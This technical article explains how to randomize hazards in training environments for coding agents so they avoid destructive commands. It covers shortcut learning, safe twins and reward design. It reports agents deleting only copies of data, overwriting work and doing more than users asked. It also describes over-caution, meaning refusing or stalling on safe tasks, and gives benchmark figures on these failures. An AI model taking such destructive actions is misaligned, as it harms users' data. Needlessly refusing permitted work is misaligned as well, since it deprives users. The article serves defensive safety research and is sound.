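# Procedural randomization of hazards in training environments for AI agents

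## Destructive actions, hazard cues and domain randomization

Procedural randomization of hazards is a method for training AI agents not to destroy things by accident. Developers put dangerous situations into the practice environments where an agent learns, and a program called the generator varies the folder names, the available tools, the wording of any warning and the way the damage would happen from one run to the next. Developers hope the agent will learn to work out what a command would do before running it, because nothing else about the situations stays the same long enough to be worth learning. The method comes from robotics, where it is called domain randomization. Hardly anyone has tested it on this exact problem, so most of the evidence comes from related work on robots, video games and agents that call tools but have nothing valuable to break.

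### How a coding agent comes to delete things

An agent here is a language model that can act on a computer as well as write. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, a list of available tools and the name of the current folder. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, typically a shell command, which is a line of text that the operating system carries out. The program runs the command, adds the printed output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no further tool call, possibly after hundreds of calls. The model therefore receives information about the machine only as text, from the prompt and the output of its own commands. Because those commands change files, the result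 of a session includes both the closing message and the state of the disk.

A destructive action is one that deletes, overwrites or disables something of value and that nobody can easily undo. Shell commands make such actions very easy. `rm -rf` removes a folder and everything inside it without a confirmation prompt, and `git reset --hard` discards edits that a programmer has not yet saved to the project's history. Users seldom ask for these commands by name. They ask the agent to "clean the folder" or "reset the branch", and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a safety document for one of its coding models, lists both as requests that mask these commands. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, treats "prepare the directory for a clean run" as an ordinary request that an unsafe agent could interpret too broadly. The user probably meant last night's output files,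 but the request doesn't specify whether to delete the hand-corrected results next to them as well.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* that careful phrasing cannot close that gap, because a complete instruction would have to list every constraint the user takes for granted. They built a system that slightly rewords harmless tasks, keeping them harmless, until an agent operating a computer does damage. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, this succeeded for up to 72.5% of the starting points among operating-system tasks. The result shows that agents can do damage without an attacker, but it does not estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong, because the system searches for wordings that lead to damage. The figure also counts weakened security settings and leaked data, as well as lost files.

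Whether a command is destructive often depends on where it runs. Resetting a database is routine on a developer's test machine but catastrophic on the system that customers use. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. The benchmark puts a model into a sandboxed project with source code, configuration files and a version history, then judges the commands it ran and the state of the project afterwards. In some tasks the request looks reasonable, and the agent has to find the evidence against it in a README file or a configuration setting. Across 716 tasks and 13 models, even the best model had a rate of harmful violations above 54%. That figure combines deletions with other failures, such as obeying malicious instructions hidden in a file, and newer models have since come out. The task design is more relevant here than the score, because an agent cannot judge whether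 a command is safe without knowing about the machine it runs on.

### What a reward leaves open

Developers train agents by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The attempts take place in a training environment, a simulated or sandboxed setting, and one run through it is an episode. In older preference-based training an episode was a single prompt and a single response, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out. An agent's episode is longer. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes it as

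$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T),$$

where $o_0$ is the task, each $a_t$ is something the model puts out, such as a tool call, and each later $o_t$ is the text that comes back from the environment. A single reward $R(\tau)$ arrives when the episode ends, with nothing in between.

The developer chooses what goes into $R$. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a weighted sum of criteria, the main one being verified task completion. An agent trained on such a reward learns nothing from a hazard in the environment unless the developer adds a term for damage. For example, an agent that deletes a neighbouring folder still receives full reward if the tests pass and the grader doesn't check that folder.

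Even if the grader does look, the penalty is still one number for the whole episode, which for current agents lasts from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to Zhang's (2026) survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*. Under the simplest algorithms, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The survey covers 56 methods for assigning credit more precisely. More importantly here, even perfect credit assignment would not establish why an action was wrong. Suppose training correctly attributes the penalty to the command that deleted a folder. The folder had a certain name and size, a warning had appeared on the screen, and no other copy of the data existed. The penalty is equally compatible with each of these as the reason not to delete the folder.

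A hazard is a situation that a designer plants in an environment, in which a natural way of doing the task would be destructive. A hazard cue is any observable feature that goes with the hazard in training, whether or not it causes the harm. For example, if deleting a folder is destructive because there is no second copy, the folder's name may predict the hazard as well as the missing copy does, even though the name doesn't cause the harm.

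An agent might be trained to free disk space in an environment where every folder that holds the only copy of some data is named "prod" (short for "production", the live system), and every folder without that name holds duplicates. The agent could learn to spare folders named "prod" and delete the rest, or it could learn to delete a folder only after finding a second copy of its data. Both rules fit the training equally well.

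| Folder | Second copy exists? | Name rule | Copy rule | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prod" | no | keeps it | keeps it | yes |
| unlabelled | yes | deletes it | deletes it | yes |
| unlabelled | no | deletes the only copy | keeps it | no |
| "prod" | yes | keeps useless duplicates | deletes them | no |

Both rules earn the maximum reward in every training episode. After training, the agent with the name rule wipes an unlabelled folder that holds the only copy of somebody's data. It also leaves harmless duplicates alone because of their label. This is a small case of over-caution, which means refusing, asking or stalling when the action was safe and wanted.

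The name rule is a shortcut, meaning a rule that depends on a cue, earns high reward in training and fails when the cue no longer predicts the harm. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which collects examples. In the paper's smallest demonstration, the researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned the corners. The paper also describes laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

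Their argument about testing also applies to agents. Fresh test cases from the same source as the training cases cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, since the two agree on all of them. An agent with the name rule would pass a thousand new tests if everything precious in them was still labelled "prod". More data from the same source doesn't help either. It is less clear how readily a language model learns such a shortcut, since most of the cases that Geirhos and colleagues discuss are image classifiers. A language model starts its agent training already knowing what a backup is, which should favour the copy rule, and what "prod" means, which favours the shortcut.

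### Domain randomization

The obvious remedy is to fill in the missing rows of the table. Roboticists developed a similar idea to address the mismatch between a simulator and a physical robot. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a vision system on simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions, without trying to make the images realistic. They hypothesized that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would appear to the model as one more variation.

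Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, give the general form. Written as a choice of the best policy, it is

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \theta,\, \xi)}\left[\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{\xi}(s_t, a_t)\right]\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights, which determine its policy (how it chooses actions). The symbol $\xi$ is the list of environment parameters. For a robot these are masses, friction coefficients and colours; for a coding agent they would be folder names, the locations of copies and the installed tools. The generator draws $\xi$ from the distribution $p(\xi)$, which the designer chooses. In the resulting environment, the policy produces an episode $\tau$ of $T$ steps. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, and the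 agent takes action $a_t$ and receives the reward $r_{\xi}(s_t, a_t)$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The inner $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways a single environment can play out, and the outer one averages over environments. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the inner average. For an agent with a single reward at the end and no discounting, the sum reduces to $R(\tau)$.

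In the usual version of domain randomization, which *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes, the generator draws new values at the start of each episode, and anything may vary except the reward and the discount factor. Names can change between episodes, but the penalty for destroying the only copy stays the same. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) stresses that the policy never receives $\xi$ itself, so the agent has to run a command to find out that a folder has no backup.

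The disk-space case shows what the outer average does. Suppose an episode scores 1 if the agent does the right thing with the folder and 0 otherwise. Both rules average 1 on the original training set, so maximizing the average does not favor either. If the generator instead flips one coin for the name and a separate coin for the second copy, all four rows of the table become equally likely. The name rule is right in two of them, so its average drops to 0.5, while the copy rule stays at 1. The row with the harmless "prod" folder matters because, without episodes in which deletion is right, an agent could score perfectly by never deleting anything.

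Randomization can still fail if name and harm disagree too rarely. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that they disagree in only 2% of episodes, and that searching for a second copy goes wrong in 5% because the agent misreads a listing or runs out of steps. The name rule then averages 0.98 and the copy rule 0.95. Training that maximizes the average will reinforce the name rule, even though the generator produced counterexamples to it.

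The coin flips worked because they were independent. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states that, in robot vision, if the right answer does not depend on some feature of the scene, training over random values of that feature pushes the network towards predictions that ignore it. A block's texture has no bearing on its position, so the network loses nothing by ignoring texture. But on real machines, a folder name like "prod" is decent evidence that somebody needs the contents, and Hu and colleagues count it as a failure when a model overlooks such signs. An agent that has learned to ignore names altogether would do worse than a sensible human whenever it cannot check for copies. So a designer probably wants names in training to be informative but not sufficient on their own, which is harder to specify than a coin flip.

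Average performance across environments can also be misleading. A policy that behaves well in 999 environments and erases a company's records in the thousandth has an excellent average unless the penalty for that episode is enormous. A robot that drops a block loses only one attempt, but when damage is irreversible, designers need to choose the size of the penalty and the share of dangerous episodes.

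### Two questions, and what could answer them

Practice in robotics offers little guidance on how much variation an agent needs before the shortcut stops working. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, noted that earlier work had tuned the distribution by hand and that nobody knew how best to choose it. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which a wider distribution covers larger differences between simulator and reality but makes learning harder and may yield more conservative policies. For a coding agent, a conservative policy would probably mean asking permission before deleting a temporary file.

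Randomization may also fail to cover the cues that matter. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states the assumption behind domain randomization as $P_{DR}(\phi_{real}) > 0$, meaning that the real world's parameters, $\phi_{real}$, must have some chance of coming up under the training distribution $P_{DR}$. This is easy to arrange for friction, which is a number that an engineer can vary over a generous range. A filesystem has no comparable list of parameters, so a generator varies only the properties its designer thought of. Any property the designer overlooked stays fixed or, worse, stays correlated with the hazard. For example, the precious folders in the generated environments might all be larger than the others or have newer dates. The fact that every training episode is an exercise, with no real data at stake, is especially hard to vary.

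Mathematical theory can prove that some shortcuts are undetectable from a given set of environments. It can also establish how many environments a learner needs under stated assumptions, but it can't establish whether a developer's laptop satisfies those assumptions.

The most informative controlled experiments leave one kind of variation out of training and then test the model on it. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this with a small language model that calls software tools. They kept an existing training program but replaced its clean examples with ones containing typing errors, decoy tools and misleading tool descriptions. The new examples included no run-time failures, such as timeouts, yet the retrained model closed about 27% of the performance gap on those failures. The training therefore transferred partly to a kind of problem it had not included. However,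 the tasks were short and tested choosing and retrying the right tool, and no score depended on whether the model had spared anything valuable. The result makes the method plausible for destructive actions, but the experiment did not test it on them.

Observations of deployed systems are the closest to the actual problem but explain the least about what causes an agent's behavior. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. On OpenAI's own test of avoiding destructive actions, the model scored 0.76, compared with 0.75 for its immediate predecessor and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. Successive models differ in many ways, and OpenAI published no version of the same model trained without the simulated user, so the scores don't show how much that training contributed. Unlike laboratory tests, deployment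 exposes agents to real machines, with folder names, abandoned backups and undocumented scripts that no designer of a generator would have thought to include.

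## How a generator varies the hazards in a training environment

A generator is usually an ordinary program that takes a number called a seed and builds an environment from it. For a coding agent, that means writing files to a sandboxed disk, making up a version history, installing some tools and composing the user's request. Developers can write the program by hand or have a language model write it. *TRACE* (2026) includes a prompt for the second approach, which describes a skill the agent lacks, gives examples of the agent failing, and asks for code with a `reset` function that takes a seed and sets up a scenario.

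The order of the random choices matters more than who writes the code. The program should first decide whether the natural action will do harm, and only then decide what everything looks like. Call the first choice $h$, which is 1 in a hazardous episode and 0 in a safe one. Let $f$ be the hazard form and $c$ the whole bundle of names, folders, tools and warnings. A generator whose cues give nothing away draws them as

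$$p(h, f, c) = p(h)\,p(f)\,p(c \mid f).$$

The cues may depend on the form, since an agent can overwrite a colleague's edits only if there are shared files, but they don't depend on $h$. Only the fact that makes the action harmful (such as a missing second copy) and the result of an honest check of that fact depend on $h$.

The generator has to make combinations of cues uninformative, not just each cue separately. Suppose half the folders are named "prod", half sit at the top level of the disk, and deleting a folder does harm exactly when one of these is true but not both. Neither the name nor the position alone predicts harm, but the two together always do.

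*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that produces tests of whether coding agents do more than the user asked. Starting from scenarios written by experts, it varies the style of the prompt, the complexity of the files, the number of distracting items, the choice of traps and how explicitly the prompt marks what is off limits. This design aims to stop any single factor from predicting the verdict, though combinations of factors still might. Like most published generators, it makes tests rather than training environments. Building either one poses much the same problem, but mistakes matter more in training, because a leftover cue that would distort a benchmark score will instead lead training to reinforce a rule that exploits it.

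When the hazard is a destructive action, the useful things to vary are names, directory layout, tools, warnings and the form the hazard takes. How many combinations an agent needs to see is a separate mathematical question.

### Names and directory layout

A generator can name the folder with the only copy `prod`, `customer-eu` or `annas-stuff`. It can call the live server `web-7` and the disposable one `web-8`, or put an important release on a branch named `tmp-fix`. With this variation, an agent should fail if it spares anything with an important-sounding name and deletes the rest. In an illustration by Qu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and a file named `.env.old`. The name suggests a leftover, but the file holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agent products they ran deleted it.

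When the generator renames a file, the file has to remain the only copy of something that matters, and every reference to it has to change too. If the generator renames a database folder but doesn't update the configuration file that points to it, nothing uses the folder any more, and deleting it may be harmless.

A generator varies directory layout separately because an agent can also learn *where* danger tends to be. The valuable data can sit inside the project, beside it, or on a network disk that looks like any other folder. A folder named `cache` can be a symbolic link (a pointer to a folder elsewhere) to a dataset that a whole team uses. Varying the layout makes rules such as "everything under `build` is rubbish" or "everything outside the project is precious" unreliable.

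In every variant, the most obvious command must still delete the valuable file, and a small change can prevent that. If `cache` is a symbolic link to the dataset, `rm -rf cache` removes only the link, while `rm -rf cache/*` deletes the dataset's files. A generator that didn't account for this difference would sometimes label an episode hazardous when the most obvious command did no damage. Shuffling the layout can also put the backup inside the folder that the agent is about to delete, which makes an episode hazardous when the designer meant it to be safe.

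### Tools and the labels on them

An agent can destroy the same folder with `rm`, with a Python script that calls `shutil.rmtree`, or with `rsync --delete`, which copies one folder onto another and removes anything in the second that the first lacks. The generator varies the tool so that the agent doesn't learn to be careful around `rm` and the word "delete" but careless around "sync" or "reset". Each tool must cause permanent loss, since swapping in one that moves files to a recycle bin would remove the hazard.

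Some evidence suggests that models learn to be cautious with specific tool names. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small language models to use an office assistant's tools and to ask before irreversible actions such as deleting an event. They tested the models on an online shop whose tools had not appeared in training. Before the training, their main model made 7 payments, cancellations or refunds without asking in 547 tasks. Afterwards it made 24, so the habit of asking had not carried over and the model had become less careful.

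As a remedy, they wrote each tool's effect into its description and renamed the office tools in a third of the generated training conversations. The count fell from 24 to 19, but the drop in violations per task was not statistically significant. They suspect that two sets of alternative names were too few. Because they changed names and descriptions together, the result doesn't show the effect of either change alone. The models also learned by imitating correct examples rather than from rewards. Still, the result suggests that light renaming will have little effect.

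Labels that mark a tool as "destructive" also belong on this axis. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, lets a tool's provider attach such labels. The provider uses `readOnlyHint` to declare whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged, and `destructiveHint` to declare whether its changes destroy something rather than add to it. The protocol's official blog (2026) emphasizes that both are advisory. A provider can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files, so the application must not trust labels unless they come from a trusted server. An unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive by default.

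Labels on real tools are often missing or meaningless. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports that in a census of 98,291 tools, providers had set `destructiveHint` on 65.8%. But the field means nothing on a tool that is also marked read-only. Only 12.9% of the tools carried a meaningful value, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled servers at random and found no labels on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. Each server labelled either all of its tools or none, so the presence of a label mostly reflects who wrote the server.

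Accuracy is harder to measure. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) compared labels with the researchers' draft judgments of how reversible each tool's action was. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools, with the label more alarming in 85 cases and less alarming in 33. Because the judgments were drafts, these disagreements can't be read as an error rate.

If every destructive tool in training has a correct label, the agent can learn to read the label and ignore what the tool does. It will then encounter a real registry where most of those labels are missing. A generator should therefore mix correct, missing and wrong labels without changing what the tools do. The agent also needs another way to find out what a tool does, such as reading documentation or trying the tool on a scrap file. AgentRobustBench (Zhou et al.) catalogues further ways to alter tool names and descriptions.

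### Warnings

A warning can be a line in a README file ("sole copy of the 2019 survey, do not remove"), a confirmation question from a tool, or a comment in a configuration file. An agent can learn the shortcut of stopping when there is a warning and going ahead when there isn't. To prevent this, the generator has to leave the warning out of some hazardous episodes while still giving the agent another way to discover the danger. If the README line was the only sign that the survey was irreplaceable, the agent can only guess in an episode without that line.

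Qu and colleagues ran a test close to this one. They wrote two versions of each scenario, differing only in whether the prompt included a block stating what the user had authorized. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took no unauthorized actions on the paired scenarios when the block was present, but the rate rose to 17.1% without it. This shows how much the agent's good behaviour depended on the statement, but it doesn't quite prove that the agent was using a shortcut, because removing the block also removed real information about what the user wanted.

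Agents seem to make much less use of warnings that they have to find for themselves. One part of SABER uses reasonable-looking requests that evidence in the project makes unsafe. Hu and colleagues recorded harm in 82.5% of the runs that counted in this part, averaged over their models, compared with 68.3% in tasks with no attacker and no such warning, where the agent only had to avoid a risky method. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a warning, but it suggests that a generator should vary where a warning appears as well as whether it appears.

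The generator should also put some warnings in safe episodes, such as a "do not touch" note on a dataset that the team moved elsewhere last year. Too many stale warnings would teach an agent to disregard warnings in general, so the project should contain clear proof that the note is out of date. However, safe episodes shouldn't reward an agent for breaking an explicit prohibition from the user, because deleting a folder the user said not to delete would be wrong even if nobody lost any data.

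### Hazard form

Changing the hazard form changes what the agent has to check. An agent that has learned to look for a second copy before running `rm` may still overwrite edits that a colleague made ten minutes ago. It may also delete the wrong one of two virtual machines if it doesn't compare their identifiers. Or it may run `rm -rf "$HOME/$CACHE_DIR"` when `CACHE_DIR` is unset. The shell then replaces the variable with nothing, and the command deletes the user's whole home directory.

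The shortcut here is to perform the same safety routine before every deletion, whatever could go wrong. In every form, the natural way of doing the task must still destroy something valuable, and there must be a safe way to do it. In the last example, printing the variable first is enough to do the task safely.

Designers can model hazards on real accidents. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based 69 families of tasks on documented incidents, security vulnerabilities or the known behaviour of tools. The families include deleting old branches and releasing a stale lock, and the destructive data tasks draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of a production database in 2017. *SNARE* (2026) assembles harmless-looking tasks from reusable fragments, some of which define what the agent may touch while others set a trap. In *SafeAgent*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026)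 pair a toolkit with a bad outcome, then have a language model write the instruction.

Another approach, used to build *VeriHarm-Bench*, is to watch an agent work and design hazards around what it does. One language model attempts an ordinary coding task, then a second model slightly rewords the task and writes a test for damage that the new wording might provoke. Unless the first model both solves the reworded task and does that damage, the second model gets up to four more tries.

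In one of the resulting tasks, the agent had to write a script that appends one file to another and doesn't add the same content twice if someone runs it again. The agent met this requirement by emptying the source file. Few designers would be likely to list that as a hazard. But a search like this finds only the mistakes that current agents already make, so it can't replace forms of hazard taken from incidents.

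### Safe twins

A safe twin is an episode that looks like a hazardous one but in which the same action does no harm. Without safe twins, an agent can still learn the shortcut of avoiding that action whenever an episode looks hazardous, however much the generator varies the hazards' appearance.

Take 1,000 training episodes, half of them hazardous. The path of the folder contains "prod" in 475 of the 500 hazardous episodes and in 25 of the 500 safe ones. A rule that reads only the name is right about 475 hazardous episodes and 475 safe ones, which makes 95%. In general, when half the episodes are hazardous, a rule that treats a cue as the sign of danger has accuracy

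$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{cue} \mid \text{hazardous}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{cue} \mid \text{safe})\bigr).$$

Now suppose the designer replaces "prod" with forty names that all mean production, such as "live" or "customer-facing", each equally likely. The accuracy of a rule that looks for the literal letters drops to about 51%. But a language model already associates these words with each other, and a rule that checks whether the name means production is still right 95% of the time, because the designer hasn't changed the link between that meaning and the harm.

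To break the link, the generator has to draw the name independently of the hazard, as with the two coin flips in the disk-space case. The two probabilities in the formula are then equal, and the name rule's accuracy falls to 50%, however common "prod" is.

| What the generator does | Cue in 500 hazardous episodes | Cue in 500 safe episodes | Accuracy of the rule that reads the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
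| "prod" mostly marks danger | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Forty names that mean production, same frequencies | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| "prod" drawn independently of the hazard | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| A printed warning in every hazardous episode and no safe one | 500 | 0 | 100% |

The last row can occur together with the third. If every hazardous episode still prints a warning and no safe one does, the agent can identify hazardous episodes with 100% accuracy from the warning alone. It then has no reason to learn anything else, and the work on names is wasted. A team that checks its generator one cue at a time can easily miss this, because the name is uninformative on its own.

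The simplest way to make a twin is to copy a hazardous episode and change the one fact that makes the action harmful. If the original has a folder with no backup, the generator adds a complete copy on another machine and leaves the request, names, file sizes and dates unchanged. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) uses a related design for testing, pairing each risky coding task with a harmless one. Its hazards come from malicious requests and planted instructions, and the harmless task mainly tests whether the agent can do that type of work at all. A training twin has to meet a stricter requirement, because the same action that was wrong in the original must earn the reward in the twin.

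### Making sure that the hazard works

The symbolic link showed how a random change can disarm a hazard, so somebody has to run each episode before an agent trains on it. Qu and colleagues do this with three scripted behaviours, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. If $T(\pi)$ is the set of traps that behaviour $\pi$ triggers in a scenario, they keep the scenario only when

$$T(\pi_{\text{cautious}}) \subseteq T(\pi_{\text{moderate}}) \subseteq T(\pi_{\text{overeager}}),$$

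with the overeager script triggering at least one trap that the cautious script avoids. They also require that the task can be finished without triggering any trap. For a training environment it makes sense to run the careless script on the safe twin as well, and to confirm that it destroys nothing there.

Running the episode catches broken hazards but not badly conceived ones, such as those whose test can fire on a harmless change or on something the user's wording more or less requested. All 1,046 candidates for *VeriHarm-Bench* had passed an execution check, in which a real agent solved the task and set off the harm test. Language models then scored the candidates, and human reviewers judged 25 of the 150 highest-ranked and 25 of the 150 lowest-ranked. The reviewers accepted 84% of the high-ranked sample and 8% of the low-ranked sample.

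Even after the ranking, the reviewers judged roughly one task in six to be faulty, although the sample was small and they agreed with each other only moderately. Such faults add noise to a benchmark, but in training they penalize an agent for doing what the user wanted.

The agent also needs a way to find out which action is safe. Hu and colleagues keep a task only if the project contains enough evidence to determine the safe course and neither keyword matching nor a blanket refusal would solve it. Such evidence can be a backup catalogue, the recorded owner of a file, or the output of a dry run, which lists what a command would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` prints the files that `git clean` would delete.

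These checks have to work as they do on a real machine. Ji and colleagues run the real version of light tools such as `git`. For services too heavy to install in every sandbox, they use imitations with the same options, output and error codes as the original. If an imitation ignored the dry-run option, an agent would learn that dry runs are useless or, worse, delete the files while trying to be careful. The evidence must also vary, because a file named `backups.txt` that appears only in safe episodes is another cue that the episode is safe.

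### Scoring what happened to the disk

Rewarding the agent for refusing in hazardous episodes teaches it to refuse, so it is better to base the reward on what is left on the disk at the end. *VeriHarm-Bench* uses two hidden tests, one for whether the agent completed the task and one for whether it did the specified damage. Four recent agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without the damage. The search had selected tasks in which agents tend to do damage, so the second figure doesn't represent everyday work. Still, a reward based on the first test alone would have counted as successes the 58% of tasks that the agents completed with the damage.

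Ji and colleagues list the objects that the agent should change and those it must leave alone, then compare the environment before and after. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) points out that a correct grader of this kind is harder to generate automatically than the task itself, because whoever writes the grader has to understand everything the environment can do.

Checking only the final state also misses some dangerous actions. An agent might delete a folder and then restore it, which leaves no trace, even though the folder would have been lost if the restoration had failed. This is one reason to record the commands as well. Qu and colleagues monitor the shell and, separately, the agent's built-in file tools, whose edits never pass through the shell.

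The score must count over-caution too. A simple reward with that property is

$$R = T - \lambda D - \mu Q,$$

where $T$ is 1 if the agent completed the task, $D$ is 1 if it destroyed something valuable, and $Q$ is 1 if it refused or stalled when it could have finished safely. Take $\lambda = 10$ and $\mu = 1$, with half the episodes hazardous and a safe way to finish each of them. A careless agent that always completes the task averages −4, an agent that always refuses averages −1, and an agent that checks first gets 1. Checking wins, but for an agent that hasn't yet learned to check, refusing everything is already a large improvement and much easier to discover. Training could get stuck there. Raising $\mu$ helps, and so does starting with episodes where the check is easy.

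Kovalenko and Redchych saw something like this when they added tasks that the agent should have declined because the necessary tool was missing. One of their models almost stopped using the shop's tools, dropping from 6.20 calls per task to 0.01. Their main model also made fewer calls, but the number of irreversible actions it took without asking rose from 24 to 42. An agent can therefore do less without being more careful, and a designer who tracks only the refusal rate won't notice.

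Ji and colleagues separate asking for clarification from refusing or postponing the task. This seems right, since a good colleague would often ask one short question about a folder of unknown origin. Asking the same question about a folder with an obvious backup is mildly over-cautious.

### Should "prod" stop meaning anything?

If the generator draws names independently of the hazard, the earlier objection applies, because "prod" is useful evidence on real machines. An agent trained where the name is uninformative may wrongly ignore it on a real server.

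Ji and colleagues provide some support for this worry. They kept the environment and the correct action fixed and changed only the instruction, so that in half the versions it placed the operation on a shared or production system. This barely reduced the agents' willingness to act. If today's agents already make too little use of such cues, training that makes the cues worthless could make things worse. (The cue in that experiment was in the user's request rather than in a folder name.)

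The usual reply is that a name can prompt a check without deciding the action. An agent that sees "prod" looks for a second copy and acts on what it finds, as a careful engineer would. This way, the agent still uses the helpful information in the name. The reply is a good one when checks are easy and conclusive.

It is weaker as a description of what training would produce. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 100 for deleting an only copy, 5 for leaving a removable folder in place, and 1 for checking (all invented numbers). If a folder holds an only copy with probability $p$, the average penalty is $100p$ for deleting it unchecked and $5(1-p)$ for leaving it alone. Checking therefore has the lowest average penalty whenever $p$ is between 1% and 80%. If the generator draws names independently of the hazard and makes half the episodes hazardous, $p$ is 50% for every folder, so the agent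 learns to check them all regardless of name.

A folder's name can prompt the agent to check only if $p$, the chance that the folder holds somebody's only copy, is above 1% for "prod" folders and below 1% for the others. Suppose the values are 60% and 0.5%. The best policy is then to check "prod" folders and delete the rest without looking. But that policy destroys somebody's only copy in one of every 200 unlabelled folders, which is the accident that randomization was supposed to prevent. The problem would be smaller if the agent could look quickly at every folder and search thoroughly the ones that sound important.

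The reply also doesn't help when no check can settle the matter, for example because the backup server is unreachable and the owner is on leave. In that case, the name may be the best evidence available.

A designer could keep names independent of danger in episodes where a check works, and give them a realistic connection to danger in a smaller set where no check works. In that smaller set, the agent would be rewarded for asking or leaving the folder alone. This brings back a little of the correlation that the twins removed. How much correlation it takes for the agent to rely on names again probably depends on how much effort checking requires and how often each kind of episode appears. The benchmarks described here weren't built to measure this.

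## Theory: how many environments are enough, and what stays undetermined

A generator with five axes of variation (names, directory layout, tools, warnings and hazard form) and seven values on each can produce $7^5 = 16{,}807$ combinations. Only 49 well-chosen episodes are needed to include every pair of values from different axes, so that each tool appears with each kind of name, each warning with each layout, and so on. Whether those 49 episodes would teach an agent the right rule is much harder to establish. Theorists have studied versions of this question, mostly for classifiers and robots. Depending on their assumptions, they find that a few dozen environments are enough, that more are needed than anyone could build, or that no number is enough.

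### Covering every pair

A table with this property is an orthogonal array. To build one, number the values on each axis from 0 to 6, let $x$ and $y$ run through all 49 pairs of such numbers, and set the five axes to

$$x,\quad y,\quad x+y,\quad x+2y,\quad x+3y,$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 7. Any two of these five numbers determine $x$ and $y$, so each pair of values from two axes occurs exactly once.

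Such tables work well for testing software, because a bug caused by a particular pair of settings will appear in at least one of the 49 runs. But a test only has to trigger a fault once, whereas training has to make every wrong rule lose reward. Suppose the designer makes an episode hazardous when $x+4y$ leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 7. Then 21 episodes are hazardous, including 3 of the 7 episodes for each value on any axis. As in the earlier example of name and position, no single cue predicts harm, but the name and the layout together determine $x$ and $y$ and so predict the harm in all 49 episodes.

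Running each row twice, as a hazard and as its safe twin, removes this shortcut. In the resulting 98 episodes, no combination of the five cues predicts harm better than chance. The table still has gaps, because three axes have 343 combinations of values and the 49 rows include only 49 of them. A mistake that occurs only when a particular tool, layout and warning appear together has a six in seven chance of never coming up.

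The original 49 episodes give the right answer for 49 combinations but not for the other 16,758. If an agent could learn any assignment of "delete" and "keep" to the combinations, $2^{16{,}758}$ assignments would fit the training perfectly. Real learners favour some of these over others, so a useful theorem has to restrict the rules that the learner considers. The number of environments needed then depends on that restriction.

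### Looking for what stays the same

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed using differences between environments to expose shortcuts. In this line of work, an environment is a large collection of examples gathered under one set of conditions, such as photographs from one country. For a coding agent, it would be a whole batch of episodes from one generator setting, so "batch" is the clearer word here.

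Their example is a classifier that recognizes cows. In one batch of pictures, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in another 90% do. Grass is a good sign of a cow in both, so a classifier trained on the pooled pictures will probably use it. Pooling discards the evidence that the strength of the link between grass and cows changes from batch to batch, while the link between a cow's shape and its being a cow does not.

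The same idea applies to deleting folders. Suppose a folder named "prod" holds the only copy of its data 80% of the time in one batch and 90% of the time in another. The best estimate of danger based on the name then differs between the batches, while the best estimate based on the absence of a second copy is the same in both.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns this into an optimization problem. Let $\Phi$ be a representation, meaning whatever the model extracts from its input, and let $w$ be a classifier that reads $\Phi$ and predicts the answer. With $R^e$ as the error in batch $e$, the problem is

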